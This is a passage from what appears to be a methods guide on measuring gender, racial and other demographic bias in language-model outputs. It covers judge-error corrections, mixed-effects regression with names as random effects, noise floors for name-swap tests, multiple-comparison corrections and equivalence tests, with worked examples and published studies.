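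*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) offers less support for combining the two kinds of label. It found that 100 human labels alone prevented false positives better than 100,000 labels from language models, and it recommends corrections mainly when missing a real effect is the greater worry. Ludwig and colleagues judged success differently, by the average size of the errors. When a false accusation of bias would do serious harm, researchers should also report the result from the human labels alone.

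If the judge gives yes-or-no answers, such as whether a review describes someone as a leader, a different formula can correct the share of "yes" answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives it as:

corrected share = (measured share + specificity − 1) ÷ (specificity + sensitivity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge detects, and specificity is the share of false cases that it correctly rejects. Both rates must be measured separately for each group. Suppose half the reviews of women and half the reviews of men describe a leader. The judge detects 70% of these for women and 90% for men, and it correctly rejects 90% of the other reviews for both. It will label 40% of women's reviews and 50% of men's as describing a leader.

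Correcting both genders' shares with the average sensitivity of 80% gives 43% and 57%, which widens the false gap. Correcting each share with that gender's own sensitivity gives 50% for both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that a shared correction can even reverse the result of a comparison between models. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) recommends correcting a classifier's average error separately for each group, using about 20 or more human-labelled documents per group.

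These corrections only bring the scores closer to what human readers would give, and human readers can be biased too. If readers rate the same sentence as warmer when it describes Claire, the correction will put that bias back into the results. Researchers can reduce this risk by hiding both names and pronouns from the readers. Sheng and colleagues replaced only the words that named the group, which left pronouns such as "her" visible.

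## Regression models for the outputs

In a balanced design, subtracting the men's average score from the women's gives a sound estimate of the average gender gap in the 1,200 performance reviews. Researchers use a regression to estimate whether the gap depends on the facts in the prompt and how much it might change with a different set of names. A regression is an equation that divides each score into a part for each factor and a remainder. It doesn't correct scoring errors, so any error that the scorer makes more often for one gender becomes part of the estimated gap.

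The researchers change the example so that the regression can take the job into account. In each cell, they request one review for each of five jobs, such as supervisor, accountant and lab technician, instead of five reviews of the same warehouse supervisor. Each job has good, mixed and poor sets of facts, and the total is still 1,200 reviews.

### The terms of the equation

The regression for the reviews is:

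score = intercept + gender + input sentiment + gender × input sentiment + wording + name + job + error

The table applies it to a single review, of Claire as an accountant with poor facts. All the values are invented.

| Term | What it measures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | Average score in a reference case, here a man with good facts | 0.70 |
| Gender | Gap between women and men when the facts are good | 0.00 |
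| Input sentiment | Change in men's average score from good facts to poor ones | −0.90 |
| Gender × input sentiment | Gender gap with poor facts minus gender gap with good facts | −0.12 |
| Wording | Effect of this wording, compared with the average of all four | +0.02 |
| Name | Claire's reviews compared with the average for women | +0.03 |
| Job | Accountants' reviews compared with the average for all five jobs | −0.01 |
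| Error | Everything else, mainly chance in sampling the text | +0.08 |
| Score | Sum of the terms | −0.20 |

The terms from the intercept to wording are fixed effects. The regression estimates a separate number for each of their levels, because the researchers want to know about those particular levels or used only a few. Name and job are random effects. Claire, for example, is one of many women's names the researchers might have picked, and they have no particular interest in it, so the regression mainly estimates how much names differ.

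### One data set, five gender coefficients

Suppose the reviews have these averages:

| | Good facts | Mixed facts | Poor facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.267 |
| Women | 0.70 | 0.26 | −0.32 | 0.213 |
| Gap | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.053 |

Because the regression includes an interaction, the gender coefficient in the equation describes the gap between women and men only at the reference level, which here is good facts. The coefficient is zero because there is no gap at that level, so it does not show that the model treats women and men alike in general. With poor facts as the reference, the same data give a gender coefficient of −0.12, and with mixed facts they give −0.04.

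Coding women as +½ and men as −½, and coding the three sets of facts so that they count equally, makes the coefficient the average gap, −0.053. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) uses +1 and −1 instead, which makes the coefficient half the gap, or −0.027. All five numbers are correct, but readers need to know the coding to interpret them.

The interaction coefficients also depend on the reference. The one for mixed facts is −0.04 when good facts are the reference and +0.08 when poor facts are. Measuring each gap from the average gap avoids this, and gives +0.053 for good facts, +0.013 for mixed and −0.067 for poor. *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments* proposes an interaction measure for larger designs whose relative size also doesn't depend on the baseline. In a study this small, it is easiest to print all six averages.

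### An average gap depends on the mix of cases

The researchers chose to give each set of facts a weight of one third when calculating the average gap of −0.053.

Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, worked out what such an average means. In a conjoint experiment, people compare invented profiles, such as election candidates, whose attributes vary at random. One of their experiments had eight attributes and 186,624 possible candidates, while its 311 respondents rated only 3,466 profiles. With so few ratings, the researchers could not compare candidates one combination at a time. They estimated what they call the average marginal component effect. For a candidate's income, the calculation would be:

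1. Take one set of values for the candidate's other attributes and for the opponent.
2. Find how much more often people choose the candidate when rich than when poor.
3. Repeat this for every other set of values.
4. Average the differences, weighting each set by how often it occurs.

No one can observe every pair of choices this requires, but random assignment removes the need to. In the simplest designs, the difference between the average outcomes for rich and poor candidates is an unbiased estimate of the same quantity.

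The weights in the last step are part of the effect's definition, so changing the mix of cases changes the effect. Hainmueller and colleagues find this useful because researchers can choose a realistic mix, but they warn that someone could, deliberately or not, choose weights that exaggerate a result. They ask researchers to state and justify their weights, and suggest equal weights unless there is a strong reason for others.

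Most researchers have followed the suggestion to use equal weights but not the suggestion to justify them. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reviewed conjoint studies in political science journals from 2014 to 2018. They found that 88% used equal weights and fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their choice of weights.

Ono and Burden had 1,583 people each choose between ten pairs of invented candidates. Among candidates for Congress, being a woman changed the chance of being chosen by only −0.09 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.71 to 1.48). De la Cuesta and colleagues reweighted the profiles to resemble real members of Congress, separately for each party, and found that women had a disadvantage as Republicans and an advantage as Democrats. They attribute the original null result to unrealistic profiles, though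 separating the parties may account for some of the change. Reweighting made little difference among presidential candidates, because the effect of gender there hardly depended on the other attributes.

The mix therefore matters only when there is an interaction. If the gap between women and men were −0.05 for good, mixed and poor facts alike, any set of weights would give an average gap of −0.05.

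### Why names need a random effect

The average gap comes from ten women's names and ten men's. Ten other names of each gender would have given a somewhat different gap, since a model may write a little more warmly about Emily than about Claire for reasons unrelated to gender, such as one name suggesting an older woman.

Suppose that reviews for the same name, facts, wording and job vary with a standard deviation of 0.20, and that names of the same gender differ with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives a t-value, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its t-value is beyond about 2 in either direction. If the researchers treat all 1,200 reviews as independent, they get (ignoring the minus sign):

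standard error = √(0.20² + 0.05²) × √(1/600 + 1/600) ≈ 0.0119

t = 0.0533 ÷ 0.0119 ≈ 4.5

This looks like overwhelming evidence. But the 60 reviews of Claire all share whatever is peculiar to her name, so they reveal a lot about Claire and nothing about other women's names. Allowing for ten names per gender gives:

standard error = √(2 × (0.05² ÷ 10 + 0.20² ÷ 600)) ≈ 0.0252

t = 0.0533 ÷ 0.0252 ≈ 2.1

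More reviews per name barely help, because they reduce only the second part of the sum. More names reduce the first part, which is larger.

| Names per gender | Reviews per name | Total reviews | t-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 1,200 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 600 | 12,000 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 12 | 1,200 | 3.5 |

Even an unlimited number of reviews of the same 20 names would leave the t-value at about 2.4. Because requests to a model are cheap, researchers can easily make the mistake of running the same few names thousands of times and reporting a tiny standard error.

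If gender had no effect, the analysis that ignores names would still find a significant gap about 35% of the time with 1,200 reviews, instead of the intended 5%. With 12,000 reviews of the same names, the rate would rise to about 75%, because the extra data give a more precise estimate of a difference that comes from the particular names.

Clark (1973) raised this problem in psychology in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. He criticized experimenters who tested people on one list of words and then drew conclusions about language in general. He argued that the words were a sample, just as the people were, and that the statistics had to account for both. In simulations by Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, tests that ignored one of the two samples could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. Judd, Westfall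 and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found that researchers still seldom accounted for both samples. For experiments in which people respond to a set of faces or words, they recommended mixed models, which are regressions that combine fixed and random effects.

Raaijmakers and colleagues later replied to Clark that experimenters rarely pick words at random (summarised in seminar slides by Schuurman, 2011). They argued that differences between words distort the results much less if experimenters match the words in each condition carefully, or use each word equally often in every condition. This holds for the jobs in the example, since every job appears equally often for women and men. The argument is weaker for names, because Claire is always a woman. Researchers can match men's and women's names for age and popularity, but they can't match them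 on associations they don't know about.

### What cancels out and what does not

Differences between names make the average gap less certain than the interaction. Every name appears with both good and poor facts, so a name that lowers all its reviews by 0.05 doesn't alter the change from good facts to poor ones. If each name shifts all its reviews equally, the interaction of −0.12 has a standard error of 0.028 and a t-value of about 4.2, twice that of the average gap. The evidence that poor facts hurt women more than men is therefore much stronger than the evidence for an average gap. Researchers who also test the gap for each set of facts should correct for the number of tests.

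The researchers could also use unisex names such as Alex for both genders and change only the pronoun, so that each name affects both averages equally and cancels out of the gender gap. A gap of the same size would then have a t-value of about 4.6. But the result would describe the effect of pronouns attached to unisex names, which may be a weaker cue than "Claire".

Differences between jobs cancel out in the same way, but only if the gap is the same in every job. If the model is harsher on female supervisors than on female accountants, five other jobs would give a different average gap. To make a claim about jobs in general, researchers need another random effect, gender × job. If the gap varies between jobs with a standard deviation of 0.04, the standard error rises from 0.025 to 0.031 and the t-value falls from 2.1 to 1.7, so the average gap is no longer significant.

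Researchers can also allow for names without a mixed model, by averaging the 60 reviews for each name and running an ordinary t-test on the 20 averages. In this balanced design, that gives the same t-value of 2.1. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend cluster-robust standard errors, which correct for groups of related responses. They treat each survey respondent as a group, and there are usually several hundred respondents. The correction is reliable only with many groups, and 20 names are too few.

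### Studies with one or two names

With one name per gender, a regression cannot separate the effect of gender from the effect of the name. Given enough reviews, a study of only Claire and Daniel can show that the model writes differently about Claire and Daniel, but not that it writes differently about women and men. Bladon and Bent's test of invented countries had this limitation because it used a single name for each language.

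With two names per gender, researchers can estimate how much names differ, but only very roughly. If they keep 600 reviews per gender and divide them between two names, the standard error rises to 0.051. The t-value needed for significance also rises, from about 2 to 4.3, because the spread between names is poorly estimated. The gap would then have to reach 0.22 to be significant, four times its size in the example. With ten names per gender, the threshold is 2.10, and the example's t-value of 2.12 only just passes it.

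Researchers who test only a few names can treat the names as fixed effects and limit their claims to those names. This may be enough, for example, if an employee named Lakisha wants to know how a particular model would write about her. For claims about a group, using fifty names once each is better than using one name fifty times.

Judd and colleagues describe the same imbalance in experiments on people. They cite a review of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 people for them to judge. They also note that editing photographs to remove facial hair and other peculiarities makes the faces more alike and effects easier to detect, but the results then apply only to faces like those. Similarly, results from a list of very similar names apply only to names like those.

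### When every term is significant

In *Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models*, Magee, Ghahremanlou and colleagues (2021) ran an early regression on generated text. They combined seven religion labels, four gender labels and ten disability labels to make 280 openings, such as "An atheist woman with OCD". The religion and disability labels each included a blank. Each of eight models, all versions of GPT-2 or GPT-Neo, completed every opening 100 times, producing 224,000 sentences. A classifier scored the sentiment of each sentence from 0 to 1.

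The regression had seven explanatory variables. Three recorded whether the prompt mentioned a gender, a disability or a religion. The other four were the length of the prompt, the length of the generated sentence, the size of the model and the size of its training data. All seven were statistically significant, but together they explained only 7% of the variance in the scores (R² = 0.07).

These results are compatible. With 224,000 sentences treated as independent, even a tiny effect is statistically significant. A low R² does not rule out bias, because sentences from the same prompt vary a lot by chance, and a small average difference can still matter if a model writes about millions of people.

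The t-values are harder to defend because Magee and colleagues do not report adjusting for the fact that the sentences came from 280 prompts and eight models. The clearest case is training data size, which has a t-value of 20.6. There were only two training sets, one for each model family, so this is a comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which may differ in other ways.

The regression also hid the largest difference in the study because it used a single yes-or-no variable for religion. Mentioning a religion raised the score by only 0.020, but this figure averages opposite effects. Average sentiment was 0.37 for prompts about Buddhists and 0.21 for prompts about Muslims, compared with 0.23 when the prompt named no religion. A separate variable for each religion would have shown these differences.

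The strongest predictor was the length of the generated sentence, with longer sentences scoring lower. Length is an outcome rather than a factor, because the model produces it. If mentioning a disability makes a model write longer sentences, and longer sentences tend to be more negative, a regression that includes length will attribute part of the disability effect to length and understate the bias. For the same reason, researchers should leave review length out of a regression on the performance reviews, unless they want to know how much of the gap remains among reviews of equal length.

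Magee and colleagues also looked for intersectional bias, which arises from a combination of attributes. They found 19 three-label prompts that scored lower than any of their labels did alone. This is weaker evidence of intersectional bias than an interaction would be, because separate effects can add up to the same result. If "Muslim" and "man" each lower the score by 0.05, "Muslim man" will score 0.10 lower, below either label alone, without any interaction. Magee and colleagues acknowledge that single labels largely predicted the results for combinations.

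The results also depended on the prompts' wording. Adding "Once upon a time" before the prompts for the smallest GPT-2 model raised its average sentiment from 0.26 to 0.41 and moved "man" from the lowest-scoring gender label to the highest.

### Yes-or-no decisions

A linear regression, like the one for the reviews, suits a score that can take many values. If the model must answer yes or no, the usual choice is logistic regression, which replaces the score with the log-odds of a yes. Bladon and Bent measured preferences between countries on this scale. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. An increase of 1 in the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but one of 95% only to 98%.

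Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, used log-odds for this reason. They worked at Anthropic and tested its Claude 2.0 model, now long superseded, on 70 decisions such as whether to approve a loan, grant parole or offer someone a job. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person. They filled each question with every combination of nine ages from 20 to 100, three genders and five racial groups:

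9 × 3 × 5 × 70 = 9,450 prompts

They recorded the probability that Claude would begin its answer with "yes" and converted it to log-odds. Because they had the probabilities themselves, they could fit a linear regression to the log-odds and didn't need to estimate the probabilities from repeated answers. The fixed effects were age, gender and race, with a 60-year-old white man as the reference. The random effects were the question and its interaction with each attribute. These interactions allow race, for example, to matter more in one decision than in another, so the uncertainty in the average effect reflects how much the effect varied across questions.

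Claude was more likely to answer yes for women, non-binary people and people of colour than for the reference man, and less likely to answer yes for older people. The effects of race and of being non-binary were smaller when names conveyed these attributes than when the prompt stated them. That comparison is less certain because the regression included random effects for the questions but not for the names.

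The regression had no interaction between race and gender, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore assumed that the gap between Black and white people was the same for women as for men. Under this assumption, the choice of reference person changes the intercept but not the estimated gap between any two groups. The assumption also means that the regression could not detect a penalty that applied only to Black women.

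The researchers checked their results with a simpler method. Within each question, they subtracted the reference group's average log-odds from each other group's average. The estimates and their margins of error were very similar. In a complete, balanced design, a reader who distrusts mixed models can usually confirm the main result this way.

Hainmueller and colleagues instead ran ordinary linear regressions on choices coded 0 or 1, which estimate the difference in probability directly and make no assumption about the shape of the relationship. Tamkin and colleagues objected that if Claude already says yes 95% of the time, the probability has little room to rise, so a strong preference looks like a weak one. Log-odds are better for comparing how strongly an attribute affects a model across decisions with different approval rates. Differences in probability better describe the consequences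 for applicants, who care whether their chance of a loan rises by 3 percentage points or by 23.

### Ratings and rankings

Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordered, but the step from 3 to 4 may not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5. Linear regression treats the steps as equal. Ordinal logistic regression avoids this assumption by estimating the log-odds of scoring above each cut-off. It does assume that an attribute shifts all of these log-odds by the same amount.

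Suppose 80% of men's reviews get at least a 4 and 30% get a 5. A single gender coefficient of −0.5 multiplies the odds of each by about 0.61, so the shares for women are 71% and 21%.

The ordinal model's assumption of an equal shift at every cut-off can fail. It would fail for the real teaching applicants in Gaebler and colleagues' study, whose racial gaps changed direction between the cut-offs of 4 and 5. A single coefficient can't describe gaps that change direction, so researchers should check each cut-off separately before relying on the model.

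When a model ranks several people, as in the rankings that Vohra and Ravikiran collected, researchers can use a rank-ordered logit. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The model first picks the best candidate, then the best of those who remain, and so on. Each candidate has a strength s, which the regression predicts from the attributes, and for three candidates A, B and C:

probability of the order A, B, C = eˢᴬ ÷ (eˢᴬ + eˢᴮ + eˢᶜ) × eˢᴮ ÷ (eˢᴮ + eˢᶜ)

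If all three are equally strong, each of the six possible orders has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If A's strength is 0.5 higher than the others', A's chance of coming first rises from 33% to 45%.

Ranks should not go into a linear regression as if they were independent scores, because when one candidate moves up a place, another must move down. With only two candidates, choosing one means rejecting the other, so the two results are perfectly negatively correlated, as Hainmueller and colleagues point out. The analysis should therefore not treat each pair as two independent observations.

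### A strong preference for the first name

Choices between two options can also depend on the order of the options. When Bhetwal and colleagues had models complete sentences with one of two first names, the models strongly favoured whichever name came first. The researchers had randomised the order, so this could not favour women or men on average. But when a model nearly always picks the first name, its choices reveal little about any other preference.

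They therefore used a mixed model to predict whether the model would choose the second name. For gender, and leaving out the other attributes, it has this form:

log-odds of second name = position + a × (male₂ − male₁) + b × (male₂ + male₁) + sentence

Here male₁ is 1 if the first name is a man's and 0 if it is a woman's, and male₂ is defined the same way for the second name. The position term is the preference for either place in the list. The coefficient a measures the preference for men's names over women's, and b measures whether men's names in either place change the preference for the first position. The sentence term allows for differences between the 30 sentences.

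The position term ranged from −0.91 for Meta's Llama to −3.09 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5 Mini. With everything else equal, Llama was about 2.5 times as likely to choose the first name as the second, and Phi about 22 times. In every model, position had a larger effect than gender, age, popularity or race.

The gender coefficient a was −0.44 for Phi and −0.79 for Mistral 7B. Leaving out all the smaller terms, these coefficients imply the following chances of choosing the second name:

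| | Woman's name second | Man's name second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 6.5% | 2.8% | 3.7 points |
| Mistral 7B | 39.8% | 12.0% | 27.8 points |

Mistral's gender preference appears more than seven times as strong as Phi's in these percentages, but it is less than twice as strong in log-odds. Phi's preference for the first name keeps both of its percentages close to zero. Tamkin and colleagues were worried about the opposite problem, percentages close to 100.

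All five models in the regression favoured women's names, with coefficients from −0.25 to −0.79. The other attributes were less consistent. Llama's coefficients for older and white names were slightly negative, as was Gemma's for white names, which contradicts Bhetwal and colleagues' conclusion that every model leaned towards older and whiter names. They report no standard errors for these coefficients, so it is unclear whether the small ones for race, from −0.06 to +0.19, differ from zero. The large number of answers does not settle this, because each model's 60,000 answers came from 2,000 pairs of names, each tried in all 30 sentences, and are far from independent.

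## Random variation and null results

A company asks a model whether to promote each of 100 invented women, then changes every name to a man's and asks again. Twelve answers change. When the company sends the original 100 requests again unchanged, ten answers change, so chance could account for most or all of the twelve changes that seemed to be due to gender.

Researchers call the share of answers that change after a swap the flip rate. The noise floor is the share that change when the same prompt runs again unchanged. If a model says yes to a prompt with probability p, two runs of that prompt disagree with probability

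2 × p × (1 − p)

If a model answers yes to a prompt with probability p and no otherwise, two runs of that prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is about 2% when p is 0.99 and 50% when p is 0.5, so close decisions contribute most to the floor, which is the rate of disagreement expected from random variation alone. To estimate the floor, researchers run each prompt several times and compare every pair of answers. If seven of ten answers are yes, 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 47%. Averaging this rate over all the cases gives the floor for the whole test.

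### How large the noise floor is

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often identical runs of a clinical agent led to different decisions. In such an agent, a language model makes a series of linked decisions about a patient. They ran 16 invented patients through the agent ten times each and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run. When they compared the runs for each patient in pairs, the decisions differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons (8.7%). The rate was lowest for moving the patient to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for advising caution with controlled substances (17.9%). The prompt gave no criteria for advising such caution, which may explain part of that instability.

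Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, with the two smallest models of known size at opposite ends of that range. Researchers therefore can't use a floor measured on another model or another decision. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested its name swaps against an assumed noise rate of 5%. By that standard, the 17.9% would look like bias even though nothing had been swapped. The study also compared each swap with 20 random word substitutions, which gives some protection against this mistake.

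Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't reliably remove the noise. It removed it for three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but a model on a commercial service still gave different answers in 2.3% of pairs. Commercial services process many requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which numbers are added, which affects rounding. Results at temperature 0 can also differ from those of a system that samples its answers. If a swap raises the probability of a yes from 49% to 51%, the answer flips every time at temperature 0, but the share of yes answers barely changes under sampling.

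Averages vary much less than single answers because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), rerunning the same set of prompts moved the average choice by 1.1 percentage points in one test and 1.7 in another. Adding an influence to the prompts moved it by 15.0 and 17.7 points, far more than random variation would.

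### Why a low flip rate is not evidence of fairness

A flip rate close to the noise floor can hide a substantial bias. For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

expected flip rate = average noise floor of the two prompts + (difference in the probability of a yes)²

Suppose a model approves women's promotions with a probability of 50% and men's with a probability of 60%, in each of 1,000 cases. If each prompt were run twice, random variation alone would flip 50% of the decisions for women and 48% of those for men, so the average floor is 49%. The bias adds only 0.1² = 0.01, which raises the flip rate to 50%. A study of this size could not distinguish 50% from 49%.

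The direction of the changes makes the bias obvious. About 300 of the 500 changed answers favour the man and 200 favour the woman. Without bias, each side would get 250, give or take 11. McNemar's test, which compares these two counts, needs only one run of each prompt. Like an average difference, it can miss opposite biases that cancel out.

### Rewording as a second baseline

Rerunning a prompt shows how much the output varies when the text stays the same, but a name swap also changes the text. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that researchers should compare a swap with a harmless rewording of about the same size, such as replacing "somewhat" with "fairly". DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead.

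They also tested four kinds of edit, two of them to gender, with three questions and two models. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the edit's effect exceeded the variation between reruns, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing. This is good evidence that a comparison with reruns alone is not enough to show that a model is especially sensitive to gender. However, with only 100 patients, the tests could have missed small effects, and a paraphrase that accidentally changed the meaning would have made the paraphrasing baseline too high.

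A bias can also matter even if it changes no more answers than a paraphrase does, because paraphrases can push answers in both directions while a gender swap pushes them against women. Yang and colleagues found such a bias by measuring the direction of the shift. They had a model decide whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Rewriting a man's biography as a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, yet the share of answers changed by gender swaps was only 0.7 percentage points higher than the share changed by paraphrases.

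### Feedback on the same essay, twice

For longer texts, researchers need a measure of how much two outputs differ. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, asked six models for feedback on student essays. In 300 essays with male words, they replaced words such as "he" and "cowboys" with "she" and "cowgirls", and they made the reverse change in 300 essays with female words. To measure random variation, they resubmitted the 300 original essays with male words unchanged.

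The researchers converted each piece of feedback into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then compared the average distance between embeddings with a benchmark obtained by shuffling the labels "original" and "altered" 5,000 times. Replacing male words with female ones raised the distance above its benchmark by 0.0075 to 0.0107, depending on the model. For the unchanged essays, the distance stayed within 0.0003 of its benchmark. Replacing female words with male ones had almost no effect.

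Random variation is therefore an unlikely explanation for the male-to-female result, although Du and colleagues tested the swaps and the reruns against separate benchmarks and didn't compare them with each other. It is less clear that the result shows bias. Feedback often repeats an essay's words, so feedback that mentions "cowgirls" will differ from feedback that mentions "cowboys" even if the advice is the same. But repeated words should have affected the female-to-male swaps too, and the study doesn't establish why those swaps had no effect.

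For three of the six models, the test also found a statistically significant difference between the two sets of feedback on unchanged essays. The differences were tiny, but anyone who looked only at significance would have concluded that these models treated identical essays differently.

### Many comparisons

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. The usual threshold for significance, a t-value of about 2, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, so an unbiased model will show a significant difference in about one comparison in 20. With 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Studies that combine several races, genders, models and outcomes soon reach hundreds of comparisons.

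The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. The Holm correction is a slightly less strict version that relaxes the threshold after each success. Both limit the chance of even one false alarm, but they miss many real effects when there are many comparisons. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, usually to 5%. It works as follows:

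1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value in position k a threshold of 0.05 × k ÷ (number of comparisons).
3. Find the last p-value that is at or below its threshold.
4. Report that comparison and all those above it in the list.

| Position | p-value | Threshold | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.03 | Yes |
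| 4 | 0.200 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.05 | No |

The comparison in position 2 misses its own threshold but counts as significant because the one in position 3 passes. Under the Bonferroni correction, only the comparison in position 1 would be significant.

Vohra and Ravikiran applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to 36 planned comparisons of racial groups in hiring, lending and medical triage, and none was statistically significant afterward. The correction only makes the test for significance stricter, so this result doesn't show that the effects are zero.

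### Finding no effect and ruling one out

A study has a null result when it finds no significant effect. The model may be unbiased, or the study may have been too small to detect the bias. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only if they know how precise the study was.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study has a good chance, usually 80%, of finding statistically significant. It is about 2.8 times the standard error (1.96 for significance at the 5% level, plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). With ten names per gender, the study of 1,200 performance reviews had a minimum detectable gap of 0.071. The true gap was 0.053, so the study had only about an even chance of detecting it.

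This number describes the design and, as *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) points out, does not show which effects the data have excluded. Researchers can use an equivalence test for that. They choose a margin in advance, ideally the smallest gap that would matter in practice, and then test separately whether the gap is above the lower margin and whether it is below the upper one. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the gap is equivalent to zero within that margin. The usual shortcut is to check that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

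Suppose the reviews of women score 0.01 lower than those of men, and the researchers have chosen a margin of ±0.05:

| | 10 names per gender | 50 names per gender |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| Minimum detectable gap | 0.071 | 0.043 |
| 90% confidence interval | −0.051 to 0.031 | −0.035 to 0.015 |
| Equivalent within ±0.05? | No | Yes |

Neither study finds a significant gap, but only the one with 50 names rules out a gap of 0.05.

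In very large samples, tiny effects are often both statistically significant and equivalent to zero. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which has more than 11,000 pairs of trials, therefore reports the narrowest equivalence margin that its data support. That margin is informative, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns against calling such a result equivalence. Every data set supports some margin, and the result is inconclusive if that margin is wider than the smallest effect that would matter.

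Vohra and Ravikiran set their margin for rankings at 0.067 places, the largest effect in an earlier study. In hiring, they could exclude any penalty for Black candidates larger than 0.052 places. In lending and triage, they could exclude only penalties larger than 0.132 and 0.232 places, respectively, so a penalty of 0.067 places remained possible. Researchers can also check a study's sensitivity by planting a disparity of known size.

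### Race, sex and pain treatment

Young and Matthews combined most of these methods in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, published in November 2026. In the United States, patients from racial minorities receive less treatment for pain than White patients, and a model could have learned this disparity from medical text. Young and Matthews described cases such as a kidney stone or a broken thigh bone and asked models to rate the pain from 0 to 10 and choose a treatment. Each case had eight versions of the patient, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. The prompt either stated race and sex or conveyed them through a name.

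In a pilot, the case included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of responses. A test like that would find no bias because the models aren't assessing the pain themselves, so the researchers replaced the rating with a description of the patient's behaviour.

They compared each patient with a White man on the same case and the same seed, the number that sets the sequence of random draws. Sharing a seed removes some of the random variation, but it complicates the comparison with the noise floor, which is how often a decision changes when an unchanged prompt is rerun with a new seed. In one Mistral model, the noise floor for the decision to give a strong opioid was 16.0%. Changing the name altered that decision in 8.6% of pairs with the same seed, which is below the floor only because those pairs shared a seed. With different seeds, changing the name altered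 18.9% of decisions, slightly more than the floor.

Study 1 gave six cases to four open models. No difference between patients was significant after the Holm correction, and every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within one point. The opioid results were much less precise. With six cases, the study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a patient received a strong opioid. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) detected biases in models' decisions that averaged 3.4 points and never exceeded 6.0, so Study 1 could have missed a bias several times larger than those.

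One apparent pattern in Study 1 seems to have come from a single name. Google's Gemma 3 rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men, who were called Greg Baker or Todd Walsh. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.010 higher than Todd Walsh's. If Young and Matthews had used only Greg Baker, they could have reported a bias against White men. They did not formally test the difference between the names, so the single-name explanation is plausible but not established.

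Study 2 used 24 configurations of 17 models, where a configuration is one model with one reasoning setting. It repeated the six cases and gave 17 of the configurations another 50 cases, which a clinician had written for an earlier study. Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, but none remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Six remained significant after the Holm correction within their own group of seven comparisons. All six favoured Black patients, who received slightly higher pain ratings or more offers of opioids than White men.

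The null result is weaker than the total of 1,386 comparisons suggests. Of these, 672 came from the six original cases, and with only six cases the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03, so none of them had a realistic chance of remaining significant after correction. The other 714 did have a realistic chance, but none would have remained significant even if the researchers had corrected for those 714 alone.

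The equivalence tests are the better evidence. All 574 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within one point. The researchers set that margin at half of a clinically important change, but they admit it is generous for detecting bias. On the 50 clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point, so a meaningful bias in the ratings is unlikely. For opioid offers, 229 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within 10 percentage points, but only 170 were within 5. Nine of the 17 configurations offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly offer one more often to any other group.

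The choice of model affected the recommended dose far more than the patient's identity did. On the clinician-written cases, the White man received the high dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another. Two copies of Gemma 3, stored at different numerical precision and run on different services, differed by about 25 percentage points in how often they recommended the high dose. A null result for one configuration may therefore not hold for another. A racial gap is just as important despite these differences, because a hospital that uses one model exposes all its patients to any gap that model has.

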